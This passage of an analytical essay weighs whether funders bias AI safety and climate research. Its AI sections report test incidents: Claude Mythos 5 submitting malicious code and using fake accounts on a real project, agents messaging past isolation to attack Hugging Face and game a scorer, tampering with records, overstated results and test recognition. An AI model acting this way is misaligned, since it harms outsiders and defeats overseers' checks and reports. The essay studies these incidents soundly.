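|---|---|---|
| The company's own safety team | Sees the model, its training and its records | Works for the company |
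| A rival AI company | Has expertise and computing power | Has a commercial interest in the result |
| A government institute | Has public money and some access before release | Usually needs the company's cooperation |
| A nonprofit such as METR or Redwood Research | Does not sell AI models | Depends on donors and on access |
| A university team | Can study downloadable models without permission | Cannot inspect the leading closed models |

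Government institutes can also check one another. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But even a public institute works closely with the companies. UK AISI described its tests of three Claude models as part of an "ongoing collaboration with Anthropic".

### Two analyses of the same attack

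In July 2026, while UK AISI was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks, some of the models acted against real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The maintainer did not accept the code.

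UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. Each had a reason to blame the other. Anthropic had trained the model, while UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the rules for some of its challenges had mistakenly forbidden the only intended solution.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 had really mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. The UK AISI team went back to the point just before the attack. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work so far, and the team edited this summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the attack.

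With around four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when left to continue its task, it still attacked. Even with 16 additions, it did so in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning, accepting bad arguments that allowed it to finish the task. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

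The team then ran the scenario on other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of them also kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would hurt a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on how the question was worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but mostly disappeared in the others. In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

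Anthropic's researchers agreed that the behaviour was misaligned. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) reports that the researchers suggested the model had persisted because of "momentum". On this theory, the model's earlier actions and its own notes implied that somebody had approved its approach.

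Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic partly credited better training, while UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. Anthropic's explanation reflects better on the company, and UK AISI lacked the information about training needed to check it.

The two analyses were only partly independent. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's work as independent, and the groups had separate funding and staff. But both studied records of the same test and discussed their findings with each other before publication. UK AISI also used its own version of Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify what the models did. A blind spot in Opus 5 could therefore have affected UK AISI's results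 too. If the correlation between the groups' errors was 0.5, which is only a guess, the two analyses together provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones.

Their agreement is still useful evidence about the charge of alarmism. One analysis came from a government body and the other from a company about to sell shares to the public, so neither needed a grant from a philanthropy worried about existential risk. METR has also received the full records of the incident for a third review.

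Anthropic has already corrected itself in a similar case. In three other incidents, Claude models had attacked real systems during tests. In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' stated belief was that the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that reading because it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased. It released the record of the most worrying incident for others to examine. This is closer to the openness Hausfather relied on, although outsiders can read the record more easily than they can rerun the model.

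### OpenAI's invited investigators

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to investigate. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

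The investigators had a lot of access. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the records covered well over 95% of the relevant messages.

OpenAI nevertheless chose the dates covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded message boards that agents had used in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could remove any non-public information, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues could not question that model, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records.

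GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. They had to trust much of its work because they could not read millions of words in six days. They warned that it might have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, which would support the charge of alarmism, or made them look better than they were, which would count against it.

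Redwood's reliance on Coefficient Giving is not a good reason to dismiss the findings. The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, but they also reported that, in the cases they saw, the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Researchers trying to cause as much alarm as possible would probably have left out that second finding.

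According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report is 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report is 91. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. The outside investigators therefore gave the public evidence it would not have had from OpenAI alone. But OpenAI supplied the data for both reports and drew on the outside investigation in writing its own, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between two independent reports.

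### A result that others could repeat

Some AI safety results are much easier to check. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

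Other teams soon tested the idea. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used downloadable models from three families, so they did not need any company's permission. They trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect in their own models and found that a small amount of training on good examples could largely reverse it.

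The main claim, that narrow training on bad behaviour can spread to other subjects, held up. But the original method, training on insecure code, had a much weaker effect on a downloadable model, which gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time and often produced nonsense. The 20% figure therefore applies to one model and one set of questions, not to AI in general.

This replication is the closest counterpart in AI safety to Hausfather's test. The teams used different models and training data, and their funding was partly different because OpenAI paid for its own work. But the replication was possible only because the effect occurs in small models, and a university's budget could not cover the same kind of study of 1,200 cooperating agents.

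### How many checkers share a funder

Six organisations worked on the two incidents of July 2026. The British government funds UK AISI, and Anthropic, OpenAI and CrowdStrike are companies. Only the two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, rely mainly on donations, so at most those two could depend mainly on Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is Redwood's largest funder, while METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the conference organiser TED.

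METR and Redwood also provided only one check of the Hugging Face attack between them. Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, according to the version of the report that Wijk and colleagues published on METR's website. The staff also have ties to the funders, since Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient Giving is more prominent as a funder of the independent groups that test models or measure their abilities. It has funded Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Epoch AI. If sharing a funder gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, the four would provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent groups. The true correlation could be much lower, because a shared funder does not make two laboratories misread their data in the same way, though it could have more influence on which questions they never ask.

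AI companies were a more important common factor in the two incidents than any philanthropy. In one, OpenAI supplied the evidence and the analysis tool and set the time limit, and in the other, UK AISI used Anthropic's technology. This dependence weakens the checks, but it doesn't support the critics' case, because an AI company would usually want a less alarming result.

### How the IPCC pools climate research

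Few readers can follow hundreds of separate studies, so both fields also have official assessments. The IPCC's procedure has four main steps:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected scientists who lead the IPCC choose the authors. For the sixth round of reports they picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees. The IPCC does not pay them.
2. The authors assess published research and write a draft, which outside experts review. Governments join the experts in reviewing a second draft.
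3. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who answered more than 78,000 comments.
4. Government delegates approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the authors. They accept the full chapters without negotiating each sentence.

Critics of the IPCC, such as Butos and McQuade, who call it a "Big Player", object to this role for governments. But the consensus requirement also gives a veto to governments that would prefer less alarm. In 1995 delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait fought hard against the conclusion, from a chapter led by Santer, that humans were affecting the climate. The meeting settled on a "discernible" human influence. Delegates can slow a summary or soften its wording, but the authors can refuse changes that contradict their chapters.

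The IPCC's review procedure has let an alarming error through. The panel's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, not a scientific study, and it remained after thousands of review comments, including some that questioned it. A few glaciologists outside the chapter's team, who could look up the source, exposed the mistake, and the IPCC admitted it in January 2010.

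### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI began at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments backed a scientific assessment of advanced AI and asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which commented on drafts. The writers had the final say over the content, and governments did not approve the summary line by line. The British government provides the secretariat. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them, but does not recommend policies.

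This arrangement is faster than the IPCC's, which takes five to seven years to complete a round of reports, and it stops a reluctant government from weakening a sentence. It also gives the chair and the writers more influence. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025, started with money from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. A sceptic could fairly ask for a co-chair who thinks the danger is small.

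The 2026 edition does not read as if it was written to please those donors. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant ways, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. It also warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. UK AISI ran into this problem a few months later.

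President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would withdraw from the IPCC, and his administration also declined to back the AI report's second edition, *Time* reported. Both assessments can continue without American support because other governments are involved.

An assessment can be no more independent than the research it draws on. The IPCC can compare measurements from satellites, ocean floats and weather stations funded by different governments. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, often has to rely on a company's account of its own model, or on a short visit by outsiders whom the company invited. Having a hundred authors read the same company document does not provide independent checks of its claims.

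## What funded research found against its funders' expectations

Outside checks catch individual mistakes, but the charge of funded alarmism concerns whole fields. A field's past results can help test it. If funders dictated findings, the research they paid for would rarely contradict them, and its errors would mostly exaggerate the danger. Climate scientists have made forecasts for long enough that others can count the errors. AI safety research is younger, so the test there depends mainly on whether funded studies have contradicted their funders' beliefs.

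### Half a century of warming projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, made between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures measured afterwards. The projections included those in the first three IPCC reports. Ten were consistent with five records of measured temperature, meaning the gap between projected and measured warming was within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

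Four of the seven misses exaggerated the danger. A fair coin lands heads at least four times in seven tosses half the time, so the misses show no sign of a lean towards exaggeration. But seven misses are too few to rule one out. If 70% of a field's misses exaggerated the danger, a sample of seven would still include four or fewer of them about 35% of the time.

A projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because its makers guessed wrong about future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also calculated how much each model warmed for a given forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance. They used

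implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Two of the remaining models were too sensitive and one was not sensitive enough.

Most of the projections did err towards danger in their assumptions about emissions, overestimating future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projections, which featured in his Senate testimony, overstated the growth in forcing by 27% and the warming by about 54%. Correcting for the error in forcing leaves an overestimate of roughly 20%, which is within the margin of error. The IPCC's 1990 report overstated the growth in forcing by 55%. Several models from the 1970s were about right partly by luck, because leaving out all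 greenhouse gases except carbon dioxide offset their other errors.

Thirteen of the 17 projections came out before 1990, and so before the growth in the US climate budget that Lindzen complained about. The four later ones were all consistent with observations on both measures, but they had less time to go wrong and wider margins of error. The comparison is therefore better evidence about climate science before the budget grew than after.

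Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's projections, so he was partly evaluating his own institute's work. The project had no dedicated funding. Its data and code are public, so a sceptic can repeat the calculation.

### Exxon's internal forecasts

Oil companies had the opposite interest from a funder who wants alarm. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, applied the same tests to forecasts by scientists at Exxon (ExxonMobil after the 1999 merger). They found 16 projections, made between 1977 and 2003, in a search of 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers.

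| | Academic and government scientists | Exxon scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 17 | 16 |
| Consistent with measured warming | 10 | 10 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 4 |
| Consistent after allowing for forcing | 14 | 12 |
| Average projected warming per decade | 0.19°C | 0.20°C |
| Average skill score | 69% | 67% |

The averages for academic and government scientists include an eighteenth projection, from the IPCC's 2007 report. A skill score of 100% means perfect agreement with the measurements, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. Supran and colleagues report that 63% to 83% of Exxon's projections were accurate. The lower figure is 10 out of 16, and the higher is 10 out of 12, which counts each graph or table once even if it contained several scenarios.

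Exxon's scientists projected slightly more warming on average than government scientists did, though the difference is well within the margin of error. If the company's interest had shaped the results, its scientists' projections should have been lower. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that the size of the projected warming did not depend on who paid, but the two groups were not fully independent, because Exxon's scientists copied four of their 16 projections from outside work and made 11 of the other 12 with academic co-authors.

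Exxon's interest affected what its executives told the public. Its chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation", and his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. A funder can leave its scientists alone and still choose which of their results to repeat. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, so Exxon did not keep everything private.

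Supran and Oreskes, who checked Exxon's numbers, have interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which also helped pay for Risky Business, supported Supran, and Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm that sues oil companies. They disclosed both ties, and their case rests on numbers in Exxon's documents that anyone can compare with the temperature record.

### Erring towards caution

Some researchers think climate scientists tend to understate climate change. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for mild ones, because their profession values restraint. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC forecasts with what happened and found underestimates more often than overestimates. For example, the IPCC's 2001 report projected a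 sea level rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the measured rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year.

They also interviewed scientists who had studied the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An agency that profited from alarm would be unlikely to react that way.

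The Antarctic case is less clear. The IPCC's 2007 report projected 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea level rise by 2100, but left out any future acceleration of ice flow into the sea because the models could not handle it. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. The IPCC's 2021 report gave likely ranges from 0.28 metres with the lowest emissions to about one metre with the highest. Compared with those ranges, the 2007 figures look too low and the highest estimates of the time look too high.

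Seeking consensus could produce this kind of caution. Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson give a hypothetical example in an article quoted at length in Outside the Beltway's *Climate Change Science is Biased*. Most scientists put some quantity between 1 and 10, while a few think it could reach 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to 10, so the report gives that range and leaves out the 100. Seeking consensus lowers estimates only when the disagreement is about the high end. If a few scientists instead thought the answer might be close to zero, the report would leave out that reassuring possibility.

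Gavin Schmidt was unconvinced in *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), where he said he thought the examples showed a preference for what scientists can calculate. He also pointed to colleagues who made dramatic predictions freely, including some who expected the Arctic to lose its sea ice in the 2010s. Stefan Rahmstorf, a co-author of the Exxon study, replied under Schmidt's post that such people were exceptions and that scientists suffer professionally for making bold claims. The dispute is hard to settle because the observational records are short. Brysse and colleagues cite the 2012 record low in Arctic summer ice as part of the pattern of underestimation, but that record still stood in 2025.

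Their review also relies on a few comparisons that share much of the same data, and they acknowledge that the IPCC's first report overestimated warming. The review is moderate evidence against a general tendency towards alarm, but it cannot rule out that funding raises estimates while professional caution lowers them.

### A government report that found little to fear

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked five researchers to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the United States. They were John Christy and Roy Spencer, who keep the satellite temperature record; Judith Curry, an emeritus professor at Georgia Tech; the physicist Steven Koonin; and the economist Ross McKitrick. All five were already known for disagreeing with mainstream climate research. They concluded that warming appears to be less damaging economically than people commonly believe, and that aggressive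 efforts to limit it could do more harm than good (Department of Energy, 2025).

In a foreword that Curry (2025) reproduced on her blog, Wright wrote that he had "exerted no control over their conclusions". That may well be true, since he could predict much of what they would write from their earlier publications. Money may not have mattered much either, since one member had described himself as an "unpaid person" available to the department, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's court complaint (2025). This is an unusually clear example of the selection reading of the charge, though here the sponsor was looking for reassurance instead of alarm.

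Within five weeks, Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University had organised a section-by-section reply, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (2025), which compared the report's approach to the tobacco industry's creation of doubt. Pielke's *Science is Not Team Sport* put the reply at 459 pages by 85 contributors. Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) reported that Dessler and Kopp submitted it to the formal record because the Environmental Protection Agency was using the report to support its plan to repeal the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. Carbon Brief consulted dozens of climate scientists for a separate fact check and rejected the report's claim about economic damage as inaccurate.

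Koonin told The Japan Times (2025) that the reply looked like exactly the kind of discussion he had hoped for. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, found very little serious criticism in scientists' reactions. She also asked whether the American Meteorological Society, which had criticised the report, really wanted deeper cuts to NOAA's budget and to atmospheric research, and suggested that it try working with the administration. Curry does not control those budgets, but the funder wanted less alarm, and her remark connects what scientists say with what their funder will pay.

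Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has often criticised climate assessments, praised the critics for their speed but thought the two documents together showed how not to assess science. He has a point, because Wright picked five people who doubted the consensus, and the 85 contributors selected themselves. Scientists who thought the report was sound had no reason to join them.

A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the five had been a federal advisory committee and that the Energy Department had set it up unlawfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The law requires such committees to hold public meetings and keep open records, but the group had met in secret at least 18 times, TribLive reported. The judge ruled on procedure, not on the science. The episode suggests that a government can get the report it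 wants by choosing who writes it, but cannot easily stop dozens of other scientists in a large field from responding.

### Forecasts of extinction from AI

AI safety funders have paid for research that could have embarrassed them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 specialists estimated the chances of various catastrophes. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the median estimates in *Forecasting Existential Risks*:

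| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The acknowledgments list Open Philanthropy among the funders. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk was far below the figure of more than 10% that Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had published that May, although his figure also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Even the specialists' estimate was well below the median that leaders of the field later gave. Months of discussion did little to bring the superforecasters' and specialists' estimates closer together.

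Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, underestimated it more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%.

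This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI, but it does not show that their 0.38% estimate is too low. The institute found no relationship between how accurate forecasters were on the short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected. Someone can also misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. The specialists gave humanity at most a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%, so survival until then would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Ten years of survival would favour them by a factor of about 1.003, if the risk is spread evenly over the period. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Climate scientists, by contrast, were able to learn within a few decades whether Hansen's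 projection was too warm.

Open Philanthropy let a result it presumably found surprising be published, but funders also decide which results to publicise. In its October 2025 appeal for more AI safety donors, Coefficient Giving cited a different survey of experts and superforecasters, who thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. It did not mention the tournament's estimate of extinction. An appeal for donations need not cover all the research, but someone who learned about AI risk mainly from such documents would hear more about the alarming results than the reassuring ones.

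### Programmers slowed down by AI

In July 2025, METR published one of the best-known reassuring results about AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own software projects for an average of about five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each.

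The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. If AI could not yet speed up experienced programmers, a runaway acceleration of AI research was presumably further away than many people feared.

METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. The largest gift described earlier came through the Audacious Project, so the trial is poor evidence about Coefficient Giving in particular. But METR exists to measure dangerous AI abilities, and a finding that AI made programmers much faster would have drawn more attention to its cause.

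In a follow-up with newer tools, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR instead estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both margins of error included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they thought AI would help most. METR could therefore no longer study ordinary programming by randomly taking AI away.

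### Epoch AI and the pace of AI progress

Epoch AI is a clearer test because Coefficient Giving openly describes it as a grantee. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, supported part of this warning and cast doubt on the rest. It reported a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them.

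Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) was more reassuring. Researchers asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still did not fully solve the task.

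Coefficient Giving announced the renewal of Epoch AI's funding in September, three months after the Mythos review. This is some evidence that it doesn't renew only grantees who report danger. But it is a single case, and the review was partly welcome because it confirmed that hacking ability had jumped. Epoch AI also has other funders, including OpenAI, which paid for its FrontierMath benchmark.

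METR's latest results are much less reassuring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) measured tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and reported that the length AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have now reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

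METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible, because a model can be very good at long tasks whose answers a program can check and still be poor at inventing a new method. Over 16 months, METR went from finding that AI slowed people down to finding that AI was improving very fast, and the simplest explanation is that the models improved. An organisation that always reported danger, or one that had set out to be reassuring, would not have published both results.

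It is also hard to say which funders would welcome METR's November result. Someone worried about existential risk would take it as a warning, while an AI company could use it in an advertisement. Anyone testing for funder bias has to decide in advance which results each funder wants, and for measurements of AI ability that is often unclear.

### What a list of contrary findings leaves out

These studies show that funders could not prevent or suppress every unwelcome result. Open Philanthropy's grantees reported a 0.38% risk of extinction, and Exxon's scientists projected as much warming as the government's scientists did.

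Contrary findings are little help in detecting weaker influence by funders, because a list of them doesn't show what share of all studies they make up. Suppose a field publishes 500 studies, and 20% of them would contradict the funders if there were no bias. That would be 100 contrary studies. If the funders' choices cut the share to 5%, a bias strong enough to mislead most readers, there would still be 25. Either number is enough to fill a long section defending the field.

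Published results also leave out the studies that nobody funded. If every funder turned down a researcher who wanted to show that AI poses no existential risk, there would be no paper to count. The selection effect of funding comes mainly from such missing studies. The reassuring AI results also mostly concern what models can do now. A funder could accept all of them and still expect later models to cause a catastrophe, so funding them threatened its case less than funding the tournament did.

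### An experiment with matched teams

Researchers could measure the effect of funding directly by giving the same questions to teams with different funders. The organisers would first ask each team how dangerous it expects AI to be, then pair teams with similar skills and expectations. A coin toss would assign one team in each pair to a philanthropy worried about existential risk and the other to a science agency with no stated view. Both teams would get the same money, deadline and access to models, and would know that their funder could renew the grant. Judges who did not know who had funded each report would rate how much danger it described and how accurate it was on questions whose answers had become known.

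The average difference within pairs would show how far researchers adapt to their funder. To detect it reliably, the experiment would need many teams. If the two groups report high risk with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a worried funder raised reports of high risk from 50% to 65%, each group would need about 170 teams. For a rise from 50% to 58%, the size of the shift in the earlier example of selective renewal, it would need about 600. Good pairing would reduce these numbers, as would asking for numerical estimates instead of a verdict of high or low risk.

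*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Teams can evidently disagree a lot without any difference in funding, so comparing one philanthropy's grantee with one government laboratory would prove very little.

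Random assignment would miss the selection effect because it removes the funder's choice of whom to support. A second experiment could measure that effect. Several funders would independently rank the same 100 anonymous proposals, and a common pool would then pay for a random sample of them, including some that every funder had rejected. The organisers could compare the findings of the projects each funder would have chosen. Since the same pool paid for every project, any systematic difference would come from the choice of projects. The experiment would also produce some of the results that normally don't exist because no one funds the work.

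Both experiments have weaknesses. Teams that know they are being studied may be more careful than usual, and a one-off grant creates less pressure than a career that depends on one foundation. The organisers could also score accuracy only on questions that researchers can answer within a few years, such as whether a safety method still works on the next generation of models, and not on extinction. Money is less of an obstacle, since 340 teams at $50,000 a report would cost $17 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.
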